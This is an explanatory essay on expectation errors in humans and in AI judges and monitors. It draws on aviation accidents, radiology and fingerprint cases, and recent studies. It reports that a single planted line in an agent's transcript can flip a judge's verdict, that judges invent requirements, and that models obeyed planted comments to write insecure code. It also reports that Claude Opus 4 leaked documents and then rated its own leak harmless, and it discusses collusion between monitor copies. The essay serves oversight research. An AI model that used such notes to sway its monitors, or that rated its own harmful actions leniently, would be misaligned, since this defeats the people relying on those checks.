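One proposed explanation is that the language part of a vision-language model is usually much larger than the image-processing part, so learned associations between words can outweigh the picture. One model's answer included a "nano receiver" that was not in the image, apparently because the phrase often occurs near the brand name Logitech. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a related pattern when they gave six vision-language models images and text that disagreed. The models relied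 more on whichever source was more reliable, but they adjusted only 11 to 82 percent as much as would have been ideal, and many answers copied the text.

The CounterCount results cast some doubt on the idea that the model sees perfectly well. In two models that Alzahrani and colleagues examined, the parts to be counted received 35 and 20 percent more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who compared attention to the evidence with attention to the rest of the image. For example, a region could get three times the average attention before a right answer and twice the average before a wrong one. The model would then attend to the right place both times, but less strongly before the wrong answer.

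Artificially strengthening attention to the counted parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. That average uses the best setting for each model, so it is closer to an upper limit for this method than to a typical gain. Weak attention probably explains some of the errors, but most remained.

### What attention weights leave out

Kundel and colleagues found that clinicians had looked at about 70 percent of the nodules they missed, and the attention results look like a machine version of this. But a person looks at one place at a time, while a model computes many sets of weights in every layer, each covering the whole image. Liu and colleagues averaged the sets within each layer. To highlight images, they used only the 10 percent of layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence. They also had to filter out isolated patches that received a lot of attention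 but were irrelevant to the question.

An attention weight also shows how much the model draws on a patch, but not what information it takes. The model could use a patch containing a dog's fifth leg to detect the extra leg, or only to identify the animal as a dog. In the second case, it would miss the extra leg despite attending to the right patch. Low attention is equally hard to interpret, because earlier layers may already have passed the patch's information to other parts of the model. Gaze times are similarly ambiguous.

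Researchers can test more directly whether a model has the information by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues report that a probe reached 95 percent accuracy on the leg-counting task using only the output of the component that processes the image. This is strong evidence that the output contains information about the extra leg. But the probe must have been trained on models other than the five commercial ones, because those don't give outsiders access to their internal numbers. A probe can also find information that the rest of the model may be unable to use.

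These findings make it unlikely that most of the errors occurred because the models failed to detect the evidence. The models are more like the crew who recalled green lights than the pilots who never saw the jet, but researchers can look for the evidence inside a model instead of relying on its memory of events.

### Safety judges with fixed ideas

Learned expectations can also override instructions. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model in scenes whose layout had always been paired with the same task in training, so the model could succeed without using the instruction. When they asked for a different task, the model never performed it. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, the same type of model followed the instruction 97 percent of the time. A second type of model followed the changed instructions in 28 percent of trials, so the outcome depends on how the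 model was trained.

The equivalent risk for AI monitors is that they apply the idea of "unsafe" they learned in training instead of the policy in their instructions. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (June 2026), Alloula, Licini and colleagues tested how well 13 AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified users' requests as safe or unsafe according to a written policy.

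In one experiment, some judges also received a short explanation of slang or events that a request mentioned. For 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges kept the same verdict more than 70 percent of the time, and the explanations brought no consistent improvement. For 194 English requests about terms and events from after July 2024, which the models were less likely to know, the judges changed their verdicts about twice as often, and their scores improved by about 10 percent. In both sets, judges changed their verdicts less often when the request used more common words.

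This result is weaker evidence that the judges are rigid than it may seem. The explanations did not change the right answer, so a judge that already understood the slang had no reason to change its verdict unless the verdict was wrong.

A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the policy, which changed some of the right answers. One version counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. A stricter version counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources. The judges needed to change more than 15 percent of their verdicts on the multilingual requests to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5 percent. Their accuracy under the original policy was about the same whether or not they could read it, which suggests they had hardly been using it.

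The researchers then kept the new policies but removed all references to safety, asking the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" with the same definitions. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, and their accuracy rose. So they could understand and apply the rules, at least in part, but did so less when the task was called a safety evaluation. This nearly meets all three conditions for an expectation error, because the requests and the rules stayed the same while the expectation changed.

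Most judges also handled an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe, as long as the requests were about sport. When the requests were dangerous in the ordinary sense, and therefore safe under this policy, the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged 15 to 45 percent of them.

Some of this rigidity may be deliberate. A developer might not want a safety judge to accept self-harm content just because a prompt labels it safe, and Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are also easier to mislead. But a company that writes its own rules for an AI monitor needs the monitor to follow them. Comparing the monitor's verdicts with human ones on ordinary cases won't show whether it does, because a monitor that ignores the rules can still score well when the rules match what it learned in training. The company would need test cases where its policy and the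 usual idea of safety lead to different verdicts.

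## Pilots who trusted a false engine-fire warning

The Air Canada crew expected two lit runways because they usually saw two. An expectation can also come from an automated warning or a colleague's earlier judgment. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported how 25 airline pilots responded to a false engine-fire warning.

The pilots flew a simulated airliner whose computers monitored the engines and displayed messages about faults. On one flight, a message falsely warned of an engine fire. The engine's instruments gave normal readings, and no other fire indicator came on. Every pilot who got this warning shut the engine down. When the pilots later explained their decision, about two thirds recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

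Shutting down the engine on fairly weak evidence made some sense, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, while a fire can destroy the aircraft. But checking the other instruments takes only seconds. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other fire indicators, and they said afterwards that the warning message alone was not enough. Their false memories are harder to excuse. An investigator who relied on them would have believed that several instruments had confirmed the warning.

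### Omission and commission

Mosier and colleagues attribute such mistakes to automation bias, which means using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. Shutting down the healthy engine was a commission error, in which people follow the aid's warning or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

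The same report describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 among students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and all but one student followed at least one. These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking on average that 82 percent of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94 percent.

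Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for those without it. But relying on the aid led to a cluster of errors when it failed.

Skitka points out that people who make a commission error may either act without looking at the contrary evidence or notice it and give it less weight than the machine's message. We can't tell from the pilots' accounts which happened, because their memories of the instruments were unreliable.

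### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Experience offers some protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms that each came with a suggested rating on the standard scale for how suspicious an image is. They believed an AI system had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent, and the most experienced, a group of only five, 46 percent. The main comparison is between right and wrong suggestions rather than with unaided reading, so it would overstate the harm if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the rest.

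Experience made no measurable difference to whether radiologists noticed the breast mass on a lung scan. It may help more here because a wrong suggestion concerns something the radiologist is already examining. An expert who can judge the image well has more reason to reject a wrong suggestion.

### A fingerprint that four examiners got wrong

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer search returned a list of similar prints. One belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody, during which an expert appointed by the court also confirmed the match. Spanish police had told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, and in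 May they matched the print to an Algerian man.

The examiners who checked the match knew what the first examiner had concluded. The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the examiners had also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear print, finding its features in blurred parts of the print from Madrid. The agreement of four examiners was therefore much weaker evidence than four independent judgments would have been. Checkers who didn't know the first conclusion might still have missed the mistake, because the two prints were unusually similar.

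*Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested how such knowledge affected five fingerprint experts. Each received a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague falsely told them it was the FBI's mistaken match from the Madrid case, then asked them to ignore that and judge for themselves. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide and one stood by the original verdict. The sample was tiny, and the experiment didn't measure how often experts change their minds about old cases without hearing such a story.

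### AI judges who heard from an expert

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind on AI judges. Each judge received the full record of another agent's work and tools to check the result, for instance by querying a database, opening files or running code. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

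The roughly 980 pieces of work came from five datasets, which covered file sorting, database changes, web research, command-line tasks and bug fixes in real software. The researchers knew from automatic checks whether each piece had succeeded.

In the control arm, the judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the work three more times with a note added to its instructions. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. It gave no reasons. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong (harmful flips).

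| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips, all work | Harmful flips by dataset | Accuracy if only wrong notes appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 36–48% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 6–48% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 12–77% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 3–27% | 66.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Its average flip rate, weighting each dataset equally, was 40 percent, the highest of the four judges. The most extreme single result was on database tasks, where Qwen abandoned 36 of 47 correct verdicts. Sonnet abandoned only 10 of 393 correct verdicts on bug fixes, possibly because it had produced those fixes and judges may favour their own work.

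Some verdicts would have changed by chance without any note, and Brown and colleagues don't report how many. But they also tested a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought the agent might have failed or succeeded. It flipped 8 percent of correct verdicts across all the judges, compared with 26 percent for the expert's note. Even if all the flips with the weak note were due to chance, chance would explain only about a third of the flips with the expert's note.

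The experiment nearly meets all three conditions for an expectation error. The judges reached the wrong verdict with the note and the right one without it, and the work under review stayed the same.

### What made a note persuasive

To find out which features of a note matter, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 failed pieces of work, a checklist of seven or nine types of fault, and a note attributing every type on the list to the work. They measured the note's effect as the share of previously unmarked faults that Sonnet now marked as present.

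A note that stated the faults as fact scored 65 percent, while one that described them as flagged and asked for verification scored 22 percent. The score also fell with less confident wording, from 62 percent when the work was called "definitely" faulty to 22 percent when it was called "possibly" faulty. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as meaningless text of the same length.

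The score also varied with the note's claimed source. It was 80 percent for a domain expert, 62 percent when the note named no source, 54 percent for an automated checker and 38 percent for an earlier AI judge. "Automation bias" is therefore an odd name for Sonnet's behavior, since it deferred more to notes attributed to human experts than to those attributed to machines.

The note influenced the judge most when it came at the end of the system instructions, where it scored 77 percent. Those instructions normally come from the people who run the judge, and developers train models to rely on them, so that training may explain part of the effect. But a single line at the end of the agent's transcript scored 43 percent, and an agent under review could write such a line itself. These scores come from one model. They measure how far its answers moved, not how many became wrong, because there was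 no answer key for the fault types.

### Condemning sound work

On four of the five datasets, a note claiming failure led judges to reverse more correct verdicts than a note claiming success did. In web research, judges given a note claiming failure failed 53 percent of the good work they had previously passed, but with a note claiming success they passed only 14 percent of the bad work they had previously failed. For database tasks, the figures were 61 and 34 percent. One explanation is that a single unmet requirement is enough to fail a piece of work, so a judge can more easily find a reason to agree with a note claiming failure.

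Bug fixes showed the reverse pattern, with 21 percent of good fixes rejected and 36 percent of bad ones approved. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the coding agent usually left behind tests that passed, which made it hard to argue that the fix had failed. They also mention that the models may have seen this well-known benchmark in training.

For most of these tasks, a misleading note would mainly cause false alarms. Code review is a worrying exception, because AI monitors often do it and a false claim of success led the judges to approve more than a third of the faulty work they had caught before.

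### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

The researchers compared each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note, and sorted the failures into three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge found the right evidence and drew the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Fabrication:** the judge invented a fact, or a requirement that was not part of the task, to support the verdict in the note. (Brown and colleagues call this "hallucination".)
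- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less well than it had without the note and stopped at the first sign that agreed with it.

In one example of over-trust, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database table. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked several of them and passed the work with 99 percent confidence. With the note, it made the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed with 70 percent confidence.

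In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files into the right folders by size, then fabricated a claim that the agent had probably worked in a backup folder while the real test checked a different folder. Nothing in the task supported this, and the judge's own check had shown that it was looking at the right folder.

In one case of under-investigation, an agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a 12-row table instead. A judge given no note about the work counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. Another judge, which had read a note that the work was complete, saw the real tables in a list but never opened them. It counted the 12 invented rows, called the use of sample data a minor concern and gave the work 95.

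A panel of three AI models classified the flips, which also included judgments on matters such as overall quality. Over-trust made up 67 percent of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75 percent of Opus's (the paper gives the Opus version as both 4.6 and 4.7 in this analysis). Under-investigation accounted for 11 percent across the two Claude judges, leaving 14 to 22 percent for fabrication. The two open-weight judges' failures were more evenly spread across the three types.

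Without seeing the panel's answers, three people then classified 97 of the flips in the judges' verdicts on whether the task had succeeded. By majority vote, they attributed 73 percent to over-trust, 18 percent to under-investigation and 9 percent to fabrication. The panel had labelled 26 of those 97 flips as fabrication and the people labelled 9, so the panel's figures probably overstate how often the judges made things up.

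In the terms used in eye-tracking research, under-investigation resembles a search error and over-trust resembles a decision error. Tools that supply missing evidence may not be enough to make AI monitors reliable, because the Claude judges usually had the evidence already.

### More checking, more flips

When given a false note, the two Claude judges made harmful flips more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, with a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The open-weight judges made them less often in longer runs (−0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen).

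Brown and colleagues conclude that asking the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem. The correlations don't establish this, because the judges decided for themselves how long to investigate. A difficult case may take more steps and also make a judge's verdict easier to flip. A judge whose findings contradict the note may also keep investigating to find a way to agree with it. In the customer-records case, the judge had finished its main checks when it wrote that it would now "reconcile" them with the expert's claim. Researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of checking to learn whether more of it helps or harms.

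### Fabricated evidence and false memories

The AI judges' fabrications look like the machine counterpart of the pilots' false memories, since both add evidence that never existed for someone else's verdict. But the pilots misremembered after they had shut the engine down, when someone asked them to explain themselves. People tend to fill gaps in memory with details that usually occur together, and a fire warning usually occurs with other signs of fire. The judges made up evidence before giving a verdict, while the real results of their checks were still in front of them.

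The pilots and the judge also often differed in what they invented. The pilots recalled signs they had not seen. In both of the detailed examples of fabrication that Brown and colleagues give, the judge correctly reported what it observed but invented a reason why the work was not good enough. In one, the task required three distinct, non-empty editing macros. The judge confirmed that the agent had written them, then marked the work down because two were trivial, although the task did not rule out trivial macros.

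Nobody could compare the pilots' memories with what they had looked at unless a device had recorded their gaze. But an AI judge leaves a list of every check it ran and what each one returned, so a person or another program can look for claims that the list doesn't support. That would expose invented facts more easily than invented requirements, because spotting an invented requirement takes a careful reading of the task.

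### Earlier scores and labels

A previous verdict can affect a judge even without an expert's name attached. Psychologists also use "anchoring" for the influence of a number seen beforehand. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. Their estimates were 25 percent after seeing 10 and 45 percent after seeing 65.

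*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on 20 texts of moderate to good quality. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4. Seven models gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

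For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave about the same lowered score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so this was not always anchoring in that sense. For a summary, a higher earlier score did raise the new one. GPT-4.1 may partly have been reacting to being told that someone had already rejected the text. The prompt also included the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score.

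The same researchers examined a system that checks whether marketing messages comply with the rules. They asked GPT-4.1 to reclassify 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 22 percent when it saw only the message, but 11 percent when it also saw the old, wrong label. Catching such mistakes is the main reason to have a second reviewer. The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 false labels for messages that the older model had classified correctly, and it adopted the false label in 17 of the 167 cases it otherwise got right.

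Labels may also affect a judge's explanation when the verdict stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple had five small open models compare pairs of summaries with the same content, one attributed to a language model and the other to an older method. With the basic prompt, swapping the labels barely changed the verdicts. Yet by an automatic measure, about 43 percent of Mistral 7B's explanations fitted the label it had seen, as did 25 to 35 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's. For the other three models, the figure was at most 10 percent.

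The study gives no margins of error and no figure for how many explanations would fit a label by chance, so it is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, it resembles what happened when examiners found Mayfield's features in the blurred print. A person who checked a judge's verdict by reading its explanation would then be relying on an explanation partly shaped by the label.

Developers also can't assume that outside opinions shift every AI judge's ratings the same way. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (August 2026), Guerra, Qu and Hu had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without the opinions of six named people. The opinions changed the ratings in opposite directions depending on the judge, so no fixed correction would work for all of them.

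### When deference is rational

How much an earlier verdict should count depends on how reliable its source is and how strong the judge's own evidence is.

Suppose a judge's own checks favour "pass" by 99 to 1, and a note says "fail". The author of the note is right 90 percent of the time, on sound and faulty work alike, and reached the verdict independently. A "fail" note is then nine times as likely for faulty work as for sound work, so the judge should divide its odds by nine:

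odds of "pass" = 99 / 9 = 11

The odds are still 11 to 1 for "pass", so the judge should keep its verdict and lower its confidence from 99 to about 92 percent. If its own checks had favoured "pass" by only 4 to 1, the same note would have shifted the odds to 9 to 4 for "fail", and the judge should have followed it.

After reading the note, the judge of the customer records went from 99 percent confident of success to 70 percent confident of failure. If those figures are meaningful probabilities, the note shifted the odds by a factor of 231. That shift would be justified only if the source were right about 99.6 percent of the time, and the judge had no evidence that the expert was that reliable.

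However, both judges changed a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their correct ones, as a judge that weighs a note against its own evidence should. Each note contradicted the judge's verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. Opus changed 65 percent of its wrong verdicts and 38 percent of its correct ones, while Sonnet changed 33 and 11 percent. Sonnet corrected 81 wrong verdicts and changed 78 correct ones to wrong. Opus corrected 150 but changed 287 correct ones to wrong, which cut its accuracy from 76 to 62 percent.

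About a third of the corrections across the four judges came from better investigation. In one web-research task, an agent claimed a film was on a director's list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. Without the note, Sonnet assumed the claim was plausible and passed the work. With the note, it found an archived copy of the page, saw the film wasn't on the list, and failed the work on that evidence. The simple countermeasures that Brown and colleagues tried reduced the harmful flips but also removed many of the corrections.

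The calculation is also valid only if the note is independent evidence. If the expert had looked only at the 200 records that the judge counted, dividing the odds by nine would count the same evidence twice. The same double counting can happen when one AI monitor passes its verdict to another copy of the same model, because both copies are likely to misread the same evidence in the same way.

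## The Kegworth crew that shut down the wrong engine

Reviewers can defer to their own earlier verdicts as well as to someone else's. On 8 January 1989, two British Midland pilots responded to an engine failure by shutting down the wrong engine. What happened next seemed to confirm their decision, and they flew on with the damaged engine. It lost power just short of the runway, and 47 people died in the crash.

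Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, reconstructed the flight for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The aircraft was climbing from London towards Belfast with 126 people on board when, at 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine began to surge, meaning that the airflow through it repeatedly broke down. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning, but no alarm or warning light came on.

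The commander took the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le ... it's the right one," he answered, and the commander told him to throttle it back. This was 19 seconds after the shuddering began. The right engine's readings had been steady throughout.

### Why the crew chose the right engine

The first officer later could not remember what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that he found them hard to read or looked at them during the six seconds when the left engine ran fairly steadily between surges.

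The commander said he suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke came from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine. This might have been a fair guess on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine supplies some of the cabin air too. He had also smelled the fumes in the cockpit, and learned of smoke in the cabin only after the shutdown. Trimble doubts this reasoning had much influence in so few seconds, and thinks the commander more likely accepted the first officer's word.

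Trimble points out that a crew without a clear reading could sensibly reduce power on each engine in turn to find the faulty one, so throttling back the right engine was not a disaster in itself. But these pilots tried only that engine, because the shuddering stopped within two seconds and so the first attempt seemed to work.

### Why the shuddering stopped

Just before closing the right throttle, the pilots had switched off the autothrottle, which adjusts the engines' power automatically. The autothrottle had been reacting to the left engine's erratic fan speed and had just lowered that engine's throttle slightly. Switching it off left the throttle at this lower setting, where the damaged engine could run without surging. So the pilots probably stopped the shuddering by switching off the autothrottle, not by throttling back the right engine.

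An example with invented numbers shows why the result was so persuasive. Suppose the crew first thought either engine was equally likely to be at fault. If it was the right engine, throttling it back had perhaps a 95 percent chance of stopping the shuddering. If it was the left, the crew might have put the chance of the shuddering stopping at that moment at 5 percent. When the shuddering stopped, the odds that the right engine was at fault would then rise from even to 19 to 1. But if disconnecting the autothrottle had a 50 percent chance of calming a faulty left engine, the odds should have risen only to about 2 to 1. The crew could have reasoned correctly from what they knew and still have been far too confident. Trimble writes that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned the connection.

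### The gauge and the interrupted review

The left engine's vibration gauge reached its maximum within two seconds of the first shudder and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. Many pilots had learned to ignore such gauges because they were unreliable on older aircraft, and this crew's training had not covered how much more reliable the new ones were. The gauge's pointer was a small light near an oil reading of the same colour, and nothing flashed or sounded at the maximum.

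Many passengers could still feel the vibration after the shuddering stopped, but the pilots apparently could not. The pilots believed they had solved the problem, which may have affected what they felt, but the vibration may also have been weaker in the cockpit.

Radio calls delayed the shutdown until two minutes and seven seconds after the first shudder. The pilots could have checked the gauge in that time, but idling the right engine had already made the instruments less useful. They could no longer compare the two engines at climbing power, when one set of readings had been steady and the other erratic. The smoke cleared after the shutdown, which finally convinced the commander that he had acted correctly.

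Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the commander announced that he had shut down the right one, some of these passengers were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. The attendants had not taken in the word "right".

About seven minutes after the failure, the commander began to review what had happened, saying, "Now what indications did we actually get". Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, permission to descend further and a change of radio frequency, and he never resumed the review. Trimble thinks that with more time he might have recognised the possibility that they had shut down the wrong engine. But the vibration reading had fallen by then because the left engine was running at low power, so he would have had to rely mostly on what the two pilots remembered.

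The reading returned to maximum when the commander added power during the approach, and again neither pilot mentioned it. The left engine failed at 900 feet. The crew could not restart the right one in time, and the aircraft crashed into the embankment of the M1 motorway.

Five months later, the same kind of blade failure occurred in the right engine of another British Midland 737-400. Those pilots checked the instruments, saw the high vibration reading, throttled back the correct engine and landed safely. So a crew could read the gauge in a similar emergency, although these pilots had probably heard about Kegworth.

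### From a decision to a plan

After the shutdown, the crew planned to land on the left engine, and they ran every checklist and made every radio call on the assumption that it was sound. They had no further reason to ask which engine had failed unless something made them doubt that assumption.

Orasanu and Martin's *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (1998) examined 37 airline accidents to which the crew had contributed. Poor tactical decisions played a part in 25 of them. Crews often continued with their original plan when conditions suggested a change, for instance by landing when they should have broken off the approach. Orasanu and colleagues later called these plan continuation errors, and classified about three quarters of the tactical errors this way.

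Orasanu and Martin suggest four contributing factors: the signs of trouble are ambiguous, crews underestimate the risk, safety conflicts with goals such as punctuality, and crews don't think through the consequences. Changing the plan usually has drawbacks that the crew must justify, which is harder when the evidence is unclear.

Kegworth fits this pattern only in part. The crew gave up the flight to Belfast almost at once, and their first mistake was misidentifying the problem. The continuation error came later, when they stuck with the single-engine landing even though the vibration had returned. Orasanu and Martin note that stress can make it harder to recognise a wrong response, and give shutting down the wrong engine as an example.

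They also warn against hindsight. Accident reports don't show how often crews continue in very similar conditions and land safely, so they can make continuing look more reckless than it was. In *Pressing the Approach*, a NASA study of 19 accidents, Berman and Dismukes (2006) argue that almost any experienced pilot who knew only what the crew knew at each moment would be vulnerable to similar errors. Someone reading about Kegworth already knows which gauge mattered, but the pilots had well over a dozen engine readings in front of them and had learned to pay little attention to that one.

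### AI models that rate their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether AI models judge an action more favourably after taking it themselves. A chat model's input is divided into turns, each marked as coming from the user or the model. A developer who wants a model to review code can paste the code into a user message in a new session, or let the model write the code and then ask it, in the same session, how good the code is. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct in the second case.

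The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. (The paper lists eleven names, but its ranking of the models leaves out GPT-4o.) The main tasks were:

- **Correctness of code:** models wrote fixes for real software problems and rated them from 0 to 10. Automatic tests showed which fixes worked.
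- **Security of code:** planted comments, supposedly from the software's maintainers, told the models to write insecure code. The researchers kept the cases in which a model had obeyed, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the change.
- **Computer use:** models rated the risk of actions in 200 prewritten scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In a separate email simulation, they could leak confidential documents and then rate what they had done.

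The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones using the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in studies of radiologists. It was 0.99 when the model rated its fixes in a new session, 0.92 when it rated them in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated a fix in the same response. Given one working and one failing fix, the model therefore ranked them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in a new session and 8 to 11 times in 100 in the original session. These figures come from one monitor, which the paper identifies as Claude Sonnet 4 in the text and as GPT-5 in a caption.

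Ratings of failing fixes rose more than ratings of working ones, so the monitor had lost sensitivity and had not merely become more lenient.

In one of the security tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the code appeared as its own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 after leaking the documents itself. Such extreme reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

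Merely telling the model who wrote the code had little effect. In a new session, a model's average risk rating usually varied by less than half a point depending on whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering did not consistently reduce the bias either.

The evidence is weaker outside these tasks. For fixed essays on ethical questions, the paper's text describes leniency as the more common result, but its table shows that seven of the ten models were harsher on essays presented as their own.

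Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little benefit from reviewing work in a new session. A model reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Its score on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms was 27.1 percent in the original session and 28.6 percent in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the reviewer in the original session could see the request behind each piece, which may have helped it. Song also discarded one of the original-session runs because its records were unreliable. And because the errors were planted, the test may not show much about how a model treats mistakes it made on its own.

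### Why fixed examples hide the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, usually written by a person or another model, because they can label the examples once and reuse them. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's fixes in the monitor's own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when the monitor had written the text itself and the text appeared in its own turn.

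Suppose failing fixes in a developer's test set almost never score above 6, so the developer approves any fix that scores 7 or more. If the monitor rates its own failing fixes two points higher, some of them will pass, and the developer could not have learned this from the test.

Fixed examples don't always hide the effect, since ratings still shifted in the computer-use scenarios, which were all prewritten. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20 percent less risky after the researchers forced them to click it. So a model is sometimes more lenient even towards an action it did not choose.

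### Self-preference and collusion

Self-preference is a different bias, in which a model choosing between texts favours its own. The style of the model's text could cause that preference, whereas self-attribution bias concerns a single text whose wording stays the same.

Self-preference also seems weaker than early studies suggested. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better. It will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the difference:

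self-preference = *P*(vote for own wrong answer) − *P*(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers to reading questions 33.5 percent of the time, but its rate for other models' wrong answers was 7.6 percentage points higher. On open-ended tasks, Gemma 2 9B had a real self-preference of 22.9 percentage points, compared with an apparent 43.5 percent. Across 16 mostly older models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty explained an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

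Khullar and colleagues think collusion is very unlikely to explain the monitor's leniency. Some researchers worry that copies of a model could deliberately cover for each other, for example by not reporting an action they recognise as a copy's work. The small effect of stated authorship supports Khullar and colleagues' view, because a monitor that meant to protect its own work should become more lenient when told that the work is its own. Their result also means that developers can't take such leniency as proof of collusion, or assume that a monitor with no hidden aims will judge itself fairly.

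### Different reasons for the same confidence

The crew and the models both judged an action more favourably after taking it, but the crew had received new evidence. The shuddering stopped and the smoke cleared, which would have been good signs if the pilots had throttled back the faulty engine. In the coding tests, the models received no new evidence between writing a fix and rating it. A model might know something useful about its own work, such as why it chose an approach, but that should have made its ratings more accurate, and they became less accurate.

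Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that seeing its own earlier answer can make a model more confident without any new evidence. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city and then had a chance to change its answer. It did so 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers hid its first choice, and 13.1 percent when they left it visible. Some of the changes made with the first choice hidden were random variation, but the model was also overconfident when it could see its answer and received no advice. Its confidence was about right when the answer was hidden.

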